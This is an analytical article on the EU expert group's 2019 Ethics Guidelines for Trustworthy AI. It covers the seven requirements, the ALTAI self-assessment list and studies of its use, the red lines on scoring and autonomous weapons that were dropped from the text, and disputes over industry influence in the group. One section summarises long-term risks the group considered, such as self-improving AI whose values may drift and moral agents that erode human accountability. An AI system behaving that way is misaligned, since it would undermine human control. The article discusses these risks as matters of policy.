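# The EU Expert Group's 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI and the Dropped Red Lines

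## The seven requirements and the self-assessment list

The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI are a voluntary code for organisations that build, deploy or use artificial intelligence. A group of 52 experts wrote them for the European Commission, the EU's executive, and published them on 8 April 2019. They are best known for seven requirements that AI systems should meet, which the preamble to the EU's 2024 AI Act mentions, and for a dispute over what they leave out. One of the experts, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, was asked to draft "red lines", meaning uses of AI that no benefit could justify. He said that industry representatives had them removed from the text.

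The Guidelines grew out of the AI strategy that the Commission announced on 25 April 2018, which aimed to increase investment in AI, prepare for social and economic change, and establish a suitable ethical and legal framework. In June 2018 the Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), with members from academia, industry and civil society, and gave it two tasks: ethics guidelines, and policy and investment recommendations. Regulation belonged to the second task. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), released for consultation on 18 December 2018, states that the Guidelines should neither replace regulation nor deter anyone from introducing it. The consultation received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the web page that accompanies the final text.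 The second report, the Policy and Investment Recommendations, followed in June 2019.

### From three components to seven requirements

The group built its framework in layers, from abstract values down to questions that a developer can answer. The top layer defines trustworthy AI as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life cycle. Robustness is social as well as technical, because a system can work as designed and still do harm where people use it.

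The Guidelines cover only the ethical and robust components of trustworthy AI. The group assumes that everyone obeys the law and offers no advice on how to comply, as the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* explains. An organisation could therefore work through the whole framework and still not know whether its system is legal. The December 2018 draft had only two components, technical robustness and an "ethical purpose" that included respect for existing regulation.

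Below the components come four ethical principles, which the group derived from fundamental rights:

- respect for human autonomy: people keep control over their own lives, and AI systems do not coerce, deceive or manipulate them;
- prevention of harm: systems protect people's dignity and their mental and physical integrity, with extra care for the vulnerable;
- fairness: benefits and costs fall justly, and people can contest decisions about them;
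- explicability: people can find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it produced a given result.

The draft had a fifth principle, beneficence, or doing good. The principles can conflict. The group's example is predictive policing, which may reduce crime but does so through surveillance that restricts individual liberty. The Guidelines contain no formula for settling such conflicts, so developers have to reason about the trade-off and document it.

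The seven requirements turn the principles into conditions for an AI system to meet. The definitions below follow the Commission's summary, and each comes with one of the group's more concrete requests.

- Human agency and oversight: a system should empower people to make informed decisions and foster their fundamental rights, and people must be able to oversee it. Oversight takes three forms. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle. With a human on the loop, a person can intervene during design and monitors the system while it runs. With a human in command, a person watches over the system's activity as a whole, including its wider effects on society, and decides when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.
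- Technical robustness and safety: a system should be resilient, secure, safe, accurate, reliable and reproducible. It needs a fallback plan for when something goes wrong, for instance asking a human operator before it continues.
- Privacy and data governance: a system should fully respect privacy and data protection, and the organisation behind it should look after the quality and integrity of the data and allow only legitimate access. It should write down who may see personal data, and in what circumstances.
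- Transparency: the data, the system and the business model should be transparent, and people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are. When a system significantly affects someone's life, that person should be able to demand a suitable explanation of how it reached its decision.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers should avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible to all regardless of disability, and involve the people concerned throughout the system's life. That includes asking them for feedback after the launch.
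- Societal and environmental well-being: AI systems should benefit all human beings, future generations included, and developers should consider the effects on society, the environment and other living beings. One thing to examine is the energy that training consumes.
- Accountability: an organisation should have mechanisms that make someone responsible for a system and its outcomes, and people whom it harms should have accessible redress. Where fundamental rights or safety are at stake, independent auditors should be able to examine the system.

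The final guidelines merged eight of the draft's ten requirements into four. Respect for human autonomy joined human oversight, robustness joined safety, privacy joined data governance, and "design for all" joined non-discrimination. Transparency and accountability stayed as they were. The seventh requirement, societal and environmental well-being, had no heading of its own in the draft.

Most of what the seven requirements cover was already in other codes of the time. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, compared ten reviews of AI ethics guidelines and found that each of the seven had a counterpart among the recurring principles. Professional responsibility was the only frequent principle with no match in the group's list. In the draft, the group's members wrote that they did not want to add another list of values and that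 their contribution would be to put values into practice. Much of that contribution therefore depends on the questions in the assessment list, the lowest layer of the guidelines.

### The assessment list and its pilot

The Guidelines of April 2019 ended with a pilot assessment list, a set of questions under each requirement. From 26 June to 1 December 2019, the Commission invited organisations to try it, and more than 350 stakeholders took part. They could fill in an online survey or share their practices on the European AI Alliance, the Commission's discussion forum. Some also gave in-depth interviews. On 17 July 2020 the group presented the final version, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), as a document and a prototype web tool.

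On the tool's website, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the group reports that feedback identified weaknesses in the list's feasibility, content, structure, and relation to existing rules and best practices. In response, the group shortened the list and made its wording plainer and more consistent. It also separated legal obligations from recommendations, cut adjectives that were open to interpretation, let users skip questions that do not apply to them, and tried to remove overlaps.

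ALTAI's questions are often more specific than those in the 2019 list. On safety, the 2019 list asked whether developers had considered the level of risk in the specific use case. ALTAI asks whether they defined risks, risk metrics and risk levels, and whether they set up a process to measure those risks continuously. On oversight, the older list asked developers to describe the level of human control. ALTAI asks users to choose from the three forms of oversight and to say whether the overseers have been trained for the job. Both lists ask how developers define fairness and whether they considered other definitions, but ALTAI also asks whether they consulted the communities that the system affects. Questions of this kind are harder to answer with a vague yes, since someone who claims to have defined risk metrics ought to be able to produce them, although ALTAI does not require anyone to do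 so.

ALTAI has more than a hundred questions in seven sections. In *How to complete ALTAI* the group advises organisations to assemble a mixed team of developers, data scientists, procurement officers, front-line staff, lawyers and managers. The answers to some questions only describe the system, while others are used to generate recommendations. In a third kind of question, the organisation rates its own compliance with a requirement. At the end the tool draws a diagram of the seven ratings and lists the recommendations.

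Nobody checks an organisation's answers, and the results are confidential, so it need not publish them or send them to anyone. No rating counts as a failure, as the group describes the diagram only as a way to find areas for improvement. Its members also decline to guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements. Organisations can also choose which questions to answer. *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, published by DataEthics.eu, which group member Gry Hasselbalch co-founded, presents this flexibility as intended, since users can draw on whichever elements suit their system.

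This is what the group set out to make. In its December 2018 draft, it already warned that trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes" and described assessment as a continuous process. It also promised a mechanism for organisations to formally sign up to the Guidelines, but the final text has none and leaves organisations to show their commitment by using the list. With a public register of signatories, outsiders could at least have seen which organisations had committed to the Guidelines.

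### A worked example: automatic braking for pedestrians

The year after ALTAI came out, eight researchers and engineers in Sweden applied it to SMIRK, an open-source research prototype that brakes a car for pedestrians. Their paper, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021), gives their answers requirement by requirement. SMIRK's radar detects objects on a collision course. If a collision is less than four seconds away, the system passes a camera image to a neural network, and the car brakes if the network finds a pedestrian. A separate component, the "safety cage", rejects images that differ too much from the training data and prompts the driver to take over.

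SMIRK was still under development, so the authors invented Company X, a supplier that sells the system to a car manufacturer, and answered the questions on the supplier's behalf. Two of them drafted the assessment, two more revised it with a focus on ethics, and four engineers reviewed it from an industry perspective. The exercise tests whether the questions make sense for such a product, not how a real company under commercial pressure would answer them.

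Many of the questions had good answers. The driver does not approve each braking manoeuvre, so SMIRK has a human on the loop, and its developers therefore need training in oversight. A dashboard light could help prevent over-reliance by showing drivers whether the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for. To make decisions traceable, the system would log each one with its camera image and radar signature, so that engineers could reconstruct it after an accident. Every question on robustness and safety applied, and the authors judged that certification under existing car-safety and cybersecurity standards would answer most of them.

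Fairness took more work. A pedestrian detector learns from images of people, and bias in those images can make the car worse at detecting some groups. ALTAI requires a definition of fairness but doesn't suggest one, so the authors had to write their own. They modelled it on the engineer's definition of safety as the absence of unacceptable risk, and defined fairness as the absence of unwanted bias that systematically favours privileged groups over others. Company X would then collect images that reflect the EU's population, test the network with a bias toolkit from IBM, and consult groups such as wheelchair users and the elderly.

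The authors also set a good deal aside as not applicable:

- questions about systems that converse with people, such as whether users might form unhealthy attachments or take the system for a human;
- accessibility, because the manufacturer designs the dashboard;
- a question on building redress into the system, because the driver remains responsible for the car;
- the whole of societal and environmental well-being, because a supplier of one component has only a marginal and indirect influence on such matters.

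The first of these is plainly right. The last removes one of the seven requirements, but the reason given covers only part of that requirement. A supplier can do little about truck drivers' jobs or the future of cities, but it does choose how to train its own neural network, and the Guidelines tell developers to examine the energy used in training. When a supplier passes a question to the manufacturer, ALTAI has no step to confirm that the manufacturer considers it. The assessment records that Company X has no ethics board and then continues.

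They concluded that ALTAI is largely applicable to driver assistance and that a SMIRK in line with it is feasible. They also proposed three revisions:

- Separate versions for the concept, development and operation phases, because many questions read as if the product were finished.
- Versions for particular industries, which task forces of ethicists and engineers would write. The general safety standard for electronic systems has branched out in the same way.
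- A reorganised list. The section on robustness and safety is too large and should be split, while the section on accountability repeats questions from the sections on safety and transparency.

The third proposal is in tension with the group's account of the pilot, which listed avoiding overlaps as one of the results. The group's term had ended in June 2020, so its members were no longer working on the list when the proposals appeared.

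### What users found in 2025 and 2026

ALTAI remains in use. Papademas and colleagues count it among the earliest and most widely recognised frameworks of its kind. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, a training framework from October 2026, uses ALTAI's headings to organise its measures, which include confidence scores on AI-generated suggestions and logs that let outsiders reconstruct a decision. The training framework divides the second requirement into parts on reliability and human safety, which comes close to the split that Borg and colleagues wanted.

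The best test of whether the ratings mean anything is in *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (September 2026), by Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud. The paper reports four separate assessments of a product recommender on a Norwegian platform where people buy and sell used goods. The three researchers, whose backgrounds are in human-computer interaction, machine learning and data protection, each did one. Before starting, they had gone through the framework together and practised on the first requirement. Two senior employees of the platform did the fourth assessment.

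The four sets of answers produced very different scores. For transparency, one researcher's answers scored zero, the other two researchers' scored around 3, and the platform's own scored about 4. Yet the platform had bought the recommender off the shelf, and its representatives could not answer several questions about how it works internally. The four scores were roughly similar only for technical robustness and safety, where all were low.

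Part of the spread comes from the tool, which has no "don't know" option. People who lacked the facts had to guess, and the diagram did not distinguish their guesses from informed answers. Part also comes from the subject. Better documents can settle whether a system resists attack, but two people with the same documents may still disagree about whether it is fair. Tokas and colleagues could not separate these causes. They studied one system of moderate importance without access to the vendor's documents, so their study cannot show how ALTAI performs on a well-documented product. They recommend using it to structure a discussion and advise against treating its scores as measurements. The platform's employees were less favorable, calling the list thorough but of very little use for evaluating their recommender, because so many questions seemed meant for companies that build their own AI.

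The tool's recommendations were sensible but general. A standard one is a "stop button" to abort an operation safely, which is relevant to a robot but hardly to an online shop. The assessors also could not see which of their answers had triggered which recommendation. Tokas and colleagues ask for examples from particular industries, much as Borg and colleagues had done five years earlier. In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) object to the format itself because most questions call for a yes or a no, the guidance on what to do next is thin, and the list has no quantitative evaluation for principles such as explainability and fairness.

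A low ALTAI rating obliges developers to do very little. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (January 2026) reports how the developers of AgeX, which estimates a person's age from dental X-rays, rated it on ALTAI. Its lowest scores were 3.66 for human agency and oversight and 3.75 for societal and environmental well-being. The developers responded to the first by adding a disclaimer affirming their respect for human autonomy, and to the second by writing about the need to assess and reduce AI's environmental footprint. They judged that the other five requirements called for no changes. The list did prompt them to examine their weakest point, as the expert group intended. But a disclaimer gives nobody more control over an age estimate, and ALTAI has no stage at which someone else could have pointed this out.

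Two of these papers propose remedies. Papademas and colleagues want to reduce the subjectivity of self-assessment with algorithms developed to rank web pages for search engines. They treat the requirements and the parts of a system as a network and calculate how trustworthiness spreads through it. People still have to decide beforehand which part relies on which, so some of the judgement moves to an earlier step. Zhou and Chen borrow from aviation, where developers set out a structured argument that a system is safe and back each claim with evidence. In their version, ethics experts or regulators would validate that evidence before anyone endorses the system.

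## The red lines that were drafted and what was published instead

The group had planned to list uses of AI that developers must refuse to build, but the Guidelines contain no such list. In October 2018, "Red Lines" was due to be one of the Guidelines' four sections, but the December draft had a list of "critical concerns" instead.

### Three ways to treat a citizen score

A city government might want to give every resident a general score for good conduct, calculated from fines, tax records and social media posts, and use it when allocating public housing.

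If state scoring is a red line, a city does not build a scoring system, even if it has good evidence that the score would reduce fraud.

If scoring counts as a trade-off, the city weighs the benefits against the residents' loss of privacy and autonomy. It must document its reasons and answer for its choice, but it may go ahead if it finds that the benefits are greater.

If scoring is a critical concern, the final text asks the city for a clear justification and for measures that are proportionate and fair. The city would have to explain its method to residents and, ideally, let them opt out. If it could not offer an opt-out, it would have to give them a way to challenge and correct their scores. After that, it could still score residents, and it would judge for itself whether it had done enough.

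The High-Level Expert Group on AI treated state scoring in two ways in its December 2018 draft. In the chapter on fundamental rights, the members wrote that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government", which is effectively a red line, though they did not call it one. Five pages later, they listed a critical concern about mass scoring "without consent in deviation of Fundamental Rights". Those qualifications suggest that scoring with consent, or in line with fundamental rights, might be acceptable. The final text includes only the concern.

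### When the red lines became concerns

Red lines entered the plan for the Guidelines in early autumn 2018. The European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018) lists five themes for discussion, none of them red lines. At that point the Guidelines were to cover ethical intent and its implementation. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), the slides for a meeting in Helsinki on 8 and 9 October, sets out four sections: core values, implementation, a checklist and red lines. The rapporteurs for the red lines were "Thomas & Urs", meaning Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. Their subgroup had an 80-minute session in Helsinki and a deadline of 21 October for its first text.

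The subgroup was still at work on 8 November, when the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Agenda AI HLEG Meeting* (2018) scheduled a three-hour session for it in Brussels. The group's slides for that day, *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), set 16 November as the next deadline for Guidelines text. On 13 and 14 December, the whole group was to agree on a public draft.

These papers give the subgroup's name and timetable but none of its wording. For the content there is Metzinger's account, in an article by the journalists Klöver and Fanta, *No red lines*. He told them that he and Bergmann had the task of defining what Europe should never do with AI. After several workshops they proposed to exclude four things:

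- research on autonomous weapons;
- citizen scoring of the kind found in China;
- automated identification of people by facial recognition;
- AI systems that operate in disguise.

All four topics appear in the December 2018 draft, which supports his account of what the subgroup worked on. They are under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", along with a fifth topic, longer-term risks.

The terms "red line" and "non-negotiable" do not appear in the draft. The nearest phrase is in engineering advice about giving AI systems "behaviour boundaries that must not be trespassed". Klöver and Fanta correctly write that both terms "no longer appear in the final version", but the terms had already gone before the public saw any version. The change of name therefore happened between 8 November and 18 December 2018, and the public consultation, which began with the draft, cannot have caused it.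 Metzinger blames the industry representatives, but the meeting papers do not show who asked for the change.

The substance had also changed. At the head of the list, the members reported "lively discussions" and said they had not agreed on how far these areas raise concerns. They also wrote that a balance must be considered between what should and what can be done with AI, whereas a red line forbids a use outright. By mid-December, the group was asking the public which uses to worry about and was no longer publicly debating which to forbid.

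### From the draft to the final text

In the final text, the list also moved from the end of the first chapter, next to the rights and principles that the rest of the document is based on, to the very end of the document. It now appears among "examples", after a passage on the good that AI can do. The table compares the draft with the text that the European Commission published in April 2019.

| Topic | December 2018 draft | April 2019 text | Change |
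|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Where neither existing law nor core values clearly justify automatic identification, the default assumption is that people have not consented. | Existing law must clearly justify it. Where the legal basis is consent, people need a practical way to give meaningful consent. | Default assumption lost, legal condition stricter |
| Covert AI | People must always know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine, or be able to find out. | Much the same, with a further rule under the transparency requirement that AI systems should not present themselves as human. | Stronger |
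| Citizen scoring | Governments should never score citizens systematically. A separate concern covers general moral scoring by public authorities. | The "never" sentence is gone. The concern covers private actors too. | Ban lost, scope wider |
| Autonomous weapons | They raise fundamental ethical concerns but can reduce collateral damage. | The concerns remain, without the remark on collateral damage. | Stronger |
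| Long-term risks | Three named risks, with explanations in footnotes. | A short paragraph that names none, and a footnote that lists them and records that many people find them unrealistic. | Weaker |

The changes on automatic identification weakened the guidelines more than they appear to. The published version has a stricter legal condition, but this adds little, because companies already need a legal basis under EU data protection law to identify people automatically, as the group's members pointed out in the draft. The published version also dropped the assumption that people have not consented, which was an ethical demand beyond what the law required.

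On covert AI, the published text comes closest to what Metzinger says he proposed. The rule against posing as a human is included in the seven requirements, so it does not depend on how the list of concerns is read. However, both versions accept that people may merely be "able to request and validate" that they are dealing with a machine, so a chatbot could leave this undisclosed until someone asks.

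The draft listed reduced collateral damage as a possible benefit of autonomous weapons and gave the example of "saving selectively children". The final text omits this and makes no argument in favour of such weapons, but it does not call for an end to their development or to the research, which Metzinger says the subgroup wanted to stop. In both versions the group supports a European Parliament resolution of 12 September 2018 that urged governments to begin negotiating an international ban.

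Scoring is the clearest case of a prohibition that was in the draft but not in the final text, though the reason for its removal is less clear. The surrounding paragraph on citizens' rights was also shortened, losing a right to be told when government bodies process one's data automatically and a chance to opt out. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group at the Commission, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that a small "legal task force" went through the document after the consultation to separate legal obligations from ethical ones. The task force may have removed the sentence on scoring because it was in a list of rights that citizens "enjoy" and EU law contained no such right in 2019, but Smuha does not mention the sentence. The group could still have moved it to the list of concerns, which has a heading on the same subject.

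The wider scope matters somewhat, because the final version would cover a private company that rated people's "moral personality", while the draft would not. Both versions accept narrow scores, such as those for schools or driving licences, as long as people can see how they work.

One defence of the published text is that a voluntary code addressed to developers is the wrong place for bans, which only legislators can impose. Smuha stresses that the Guidelines and the group's second report belong together, and that in the second the members called for exploring binding rules on the critical concerns. They went further on AI-enabled mass scoring, recommending in June 2019 that the EU ban it, as reported in Access Now's *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*. That defence explains why the Guidelines have no penalties but not why they have no red lines,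 since a voluntary code can still advise people never to do something, as the December draft did.

### The dispute over long-term risks

The topic that divided the group most was the fifth, which is not among the red lines that Klöver and Fanta list. In the draft the members named three developments that they placed in the distant future:

- Artificial consciousness, meaning AI systems with subjective experience. It could create large amounts of suffering, and some future systems might have a claim to rights. The members noted that laboratories in France, the USA and Japan were already trying to build it.
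- Artificial moral agents, which reach moral judgements of their own and act on them. Such systems could make it hard to keep responsibility and accountability in human hands.
- Self-improving general AI, which develops a more powerful successor without supervision, and so on through further generations. Its designers might build in human values with great care and still have no assurance that the values would last through the process.

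The argument for including them was that the damage could be very high even if the probability is very low, so it is worth spending resources now to reduce the uncertainty. The members flagged the passage as "highly controversial" and asked the public for views.

The public was as divided as the group, and Smuha calls this the most blatant example of conflicting comments in the consultation. The group kept arguing until the last hour of its last meeting before adoption, in March 2019. Most members accepted that long-term risks deserve assessment, but they could not agree on whether general AI and artificial moral agents were such risks.

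According to Klöver and Fanta, Virginia Dignum, an AI ethicist at Umeå University, and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, threatened to withdraw from the group if the passage stayed. The journalists do not identify who told them this, and they quote neither member. If the report is right, the threat would have carried weight because both had co-written AI4People, the 2018 framework from which the draft took its five ethical principles. It would also mean that academics, as well as companies, wanted the passage removed. Smuha likewise writes that on the most controversial points, including this one, the divisions often did not follow the stakeholder groups.

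The final text still has a short paragraph on potential longer-term concerns, which recommends assessing them regularly, so Klöver and Fanta overstate the change when they write that the section "disappeared completely" and left only a hint in a footnote. But the paragraph doesn't explain what might go wrong. Both versions also assume that AI is domain-specific, a premise the group could agree on but which general-purpose models have since made outdated.

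Haggstrom (2019), an outsider to the group, recalls working with Metzinger towards the end on text for the Guidelines, none of which made it into the final version. His account, in the blog post *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* from the day after publication, also quotes an op-ed in which Metzinger complained that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed". There is a more ordinary explanation for the missing case studies. The members had promised four, on healthcare, driving, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement. Smuha writes that the group had planned to try out the assessment list on a few use cases before releasing it but ran out of time.

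### Whether anything stayed non-negotiable

Metzinger's claim to Klöver and Fanta that "there are no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document" is wrong if taken literally. Under the final text, certain fundamental rights and the principles linked to them, such as human dignity, are "absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise", and a system "should not proceed in that form" if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

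The warning that not everything can be traded off was new in the final version. In the December draft, the group had said only that there was no set way to deal with conflicts between principles and that returning to the underlying rights might help. Smuha traces the change to the consultation, in which people asked for guidance on such conflicts. The group added the warning along with a section on trade-offs, which made the final text firmer than the draft on this point.

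Under the clause, a developer whose system violates human dignity cannot defend it by pointing to lower costs or fewer crimes. A machine built to humiliate prisoners would fail the test however well it kept order. But hardly anyone proposes such machines, and it is difficult to decide whether the uses people do propose violate dignity.

The city's conduct score shows the difficulty. According to the final text, respecting dignity means treating people as moral subjects and not merely as objects to be "sifted, sorted, scored, herded, conditioned or manipulated". Scoring is on that list, and dignity is absolute, so a reader could conclude that the city must drop its plan. The city would reply that it does not treat residents *merely* as objects, since it explains the score and hears appeals. It could add that the same document permits scoring that is justified, proportionate and fair, so not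 all scoring can violate dignity. Both readings are reasonable, and the Guidelines do not appoint anyone to choose between them.

A red line on state scoring would have settled the matter in advance by prohibiting the use itself, so no one would have had to argue about what dignity requires. Metzinger's complaint holds for rules of this kind, since the final text has none for the uses on his list apart from the partial rule on covert AI. The clause on absolute rights is no substitute, because even a city that accepted the stricter reading would have to give up its plan only "in that form" and could redesign the score and apply the test again.

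## The charge of ethics washing and industry's part in the group

Metzinger saw the loss of the red lines as more than an ordinary committee defeat. On 19 March 2019, three weeks before the Guidelines came out, he defined "ethics washing" in a presentation at the European Parliament as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or deter regulation, or to substitute for it.

The words "in order to" make this a claim about motives. Paying for a debate that slows down a law is ethics washing only if the company wanted the delay. Outsiders can rarely establish a motive directly, so the charge depends on circumstantial evidence about how much power industry had in the group, who removed the red lines, and whether the ethics work held up legislation.

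Metzinger took the charge to a wider public in April 2019 with *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an article for the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. He also wrote that the Guidelines were "the best in the world on the subject" and that the United States and China had nothing comparable. In a passage that Haggstrom quotes, he called the Guidelines' legal basis in European fundamental values "excellent". In much harsher passages, which appear in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described the Guidelines as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and ethics debates as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy.

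The praise is compatible with the charge, because a code can be better than all its rivals and still help companies postpone a law. A good code may even delay a law more effectively than a poor one, because it gives legislators more reason to be content with it.

### Ethics washing, ethics shopping and compromise

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission, used the term "ethics shopping" in 2018 for moving AI development to regions with lower ethical standards. Companies that do this escape strict rules, whereas ethics washing is an attempt to stop legislators from making such rules. Industry representatives used the risk of relocation to argue against high standards. In *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), an interview with the German higher-education magazine Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger conceded that this was a good argument but still thought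 Europe was right to insist on its standards.

An honest compromise is hard to tell from ethics washing because both can produce the same weak text. Wagner (2018) argued in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* that companies and governments often see ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. He also proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethics initiative seriously, which appear in DataEthics.eu's *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation*. The table applies these criteria to the expert group.

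| Wagner's criterion | The group's record |
|---|---|
| Early and regular involvement of all stakeholders | Partly met. The public could comment on the draft, but by then the red lines had gone. |
| Independent oversight from outside | Not met. Nobody checks how organisations apply the Guidelines. |
| Openness about the reasons for decisions | Partly met. The group published a summary of the comments and its response to them, but its meeting papers do not show who wanted the red lines removed. |
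| A stable list of standards, with reasons for choosing them | Met. The group derived its principles from fundamental rights. |
| Ethics does not replace human rights | Met in the text, which treats compliance with the law as a precondition. |
| A clear account of how the code relates to law, including conflicts | Partly met. The group separated legal from ethical duties, but on conflicts between them it wrote only that society should try to align them. |

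The weak points are oversight and openness. A group that wanted to stall would have fallen short on both, but a group with too little time might have as well.

### Half the seats

Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company representatives among the 52 members, from firms such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Including lobbying associations, the total was 26. By contrast, they counted four ethics experts and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights.

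The earlier count of ten civil society members is probably too high. *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022) put the group's final membership at 50: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. The earlier count may therefore have included public bodies. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) counted 56 members, including 26 business representatives and, again, six civil society organisations. That total may include people who had left, since the Commission replaced departing members from a reserve list. All these counts give business about half the seats. Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI* complained of a business majority, which none of the counts shows, although a member of the digital rights organisation's own staff sat in the group.

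Breton's explanation was that the group also had to advise on policy and investment, and that the Commission needed companies of different sizes from different sectors. But the Commission had at first planned for more civil society experts and fewer companies, according to internal documents cited by EUobserver. The European Trade Union Confederation joined only because an affiliated union gave up its place.

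Some companies also had more influence than a single seat would give them. SAP had an employee in the group and belonged to DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's main lobby in Brussels, which had its own seat. The group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on SAP's supervisory board.

EUobserver also found that at least nine of the academic and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. Google and Microsoft, for example, funded Luciano Floridi's laboratory at Oxford. Andrea Renda, another academic member, held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Both said that the money had not influenced their work. Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, suggested that funding can have an effect without changing anyone's mind, because academics who are critical of the industry are less likely to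 apply for posts that it funds. Still, funding is a poor guide to how members behaved, since Access Now also takes money from technology companies and it pushed for red lines.

Whether half the seats gave industry control depends on how the group made decisions. Its rules called for consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed. Smuha argues that this prevented any stakeholder group from imposing its views on the others. She is right that no group could add text on its own, but a few determined opponents could keep a red line out, because consensus required everyone's agreement. Even in a simple majority vote, 26 of the 52 members could have blocked one, so industry did not need a majority to defeat the red lines.

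Other members also blocked proposals. Google's representative, Jakob Uszkoreit, proposed copying part of his company's ethics guidelines into the text. Sabine Köszegi of the Technical University of Vienna and Thiébault Weber of the trade union confederation told EUobserver that the group refused.

Any member could also have declined to sign the Guidelines and written a dissent. Nobody did, including Metzinger, although a dissent would have put his four proposed exclusions on the public record. But a philosopher's refusal would have mattered less than a company's. The Commission had invited companies because they would have to apply the voluntary code, so if they had withdrawn, the Guidelines would have lost many of their intended users.

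Some outsiders thought the December draft showed industry's influence. The EKD Brussels Office (2019), which represents Germany's Protestant churches, said in the consultation that the draft gave concrete examples of AI's opportunities but was vague about its risks, and seemed "business-friendly". Smuha reports that some people found the tone too optimistic and others too negative.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) described the expert group as "dominated by industry representatives". Two years later the campaign group examined the committee that drafts technical standards for the AI Act. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) puts business at 55% of that committee's 143 members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) puts civil society at 9%, a slightly smaller share than in the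 expert group. In June 2026 four organisations asked the Commission to revoke the appointment of its AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, because he chairs the supervisory board of Siemens (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission to revoke AI envoy appointment*). These cases make the complaint about the expert group more plausible as part of a pattern, but they are not evidence of what its members did in 2018.

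### Who had the red lines removed

The main evidence for that is the testimony of two members. Metzinger made the accusation to Klöver and Fanta in 2019 and later repeated it to EUobserver in more detail. He said that after several meetings of his subgroup, Ala-Pietilä told him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses of AI, and that industry representatives had issued an ultimatum: "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving."

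Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure that AI came off well and that the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to them and did not respond to EUobserver. In DIGITALEUROPE's statement on the day of publication, *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she praised the "very diverse" group and said that its members had worked hard to find consensus, but did not mention red lines.

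The two accounts are consistent with each other and with the dates in the meeting papers, but both witnesses were on the losing side. When Pachl spoke to the journalists, she was also preparing the policy recommendations with Bonefeld-Dahl, and their preliminary talks had already become heated. Pachl had dealt with her opponent directly, and she also had a reason to criticise her in public.

Metzinger had interests of his own. He represented the European University Association, and he wanted universities to take over the ethics debate and the EU to spend an eighth of its AI research budget on ethics, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). These interests are a reason to be careful with his remedy, but they give him no obvious motive to invent an ultimatum.

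Accounts from other members add little. Daniel Leufer of Access Now told EUobserver that his organisation had criticised industry's dominance and pushed for red lines. This confirms that members fought over them but does not show who won or how. Smuha writes that divisions often cut across the stakeholder groups, but her examples are general AI and the principle of beneficence, so she does not contradict Metzinger on the red lines. She was also the group's coordinator, defending a process she had helped to run.

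Industry representatives therefore probably demanded the removal of the words, and the chair probably passed the demand on. It is less certain that all four prohibitions would have survived without those representatives. Metzinger's co-rapporteur, Bergmann, came from industry. Metzinger told Forschung & Lehre that many members wanted restrictions on autonomous weapons, while others preferred to leave the matter to national governments, a view someone could hold without any commercial interest. In Metzinger's opinion, the arms lobby was to blame for the later omission of such weapons from the Commission's proposed law.

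### Whether the ethics work delayed the law

Klöver and Fanta report that the group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared the Guidelines would be late. They add that the pause suited DIGITALEUROPE and its member companies because it gave them more time before any binding rules.

The group's workload is a simpler explanation for the pause. The Commission had given it nine months to write the Guidelines, and the second report was due soon afterwards. Smuha compares this with another Commission expert group, on digital change and the labour market, which also had nine months but only nine members who had to agree. Despite the pause, the group published its policy recommendations on time.

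Industry's involvement may still have weakened the group's work. Pachl called the advice on regulation "a rather watered-down part of the overall report". But the group asked the EU to consider compulsory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. It would probably not have recommended this if all its members had wanted to avoid regulation.

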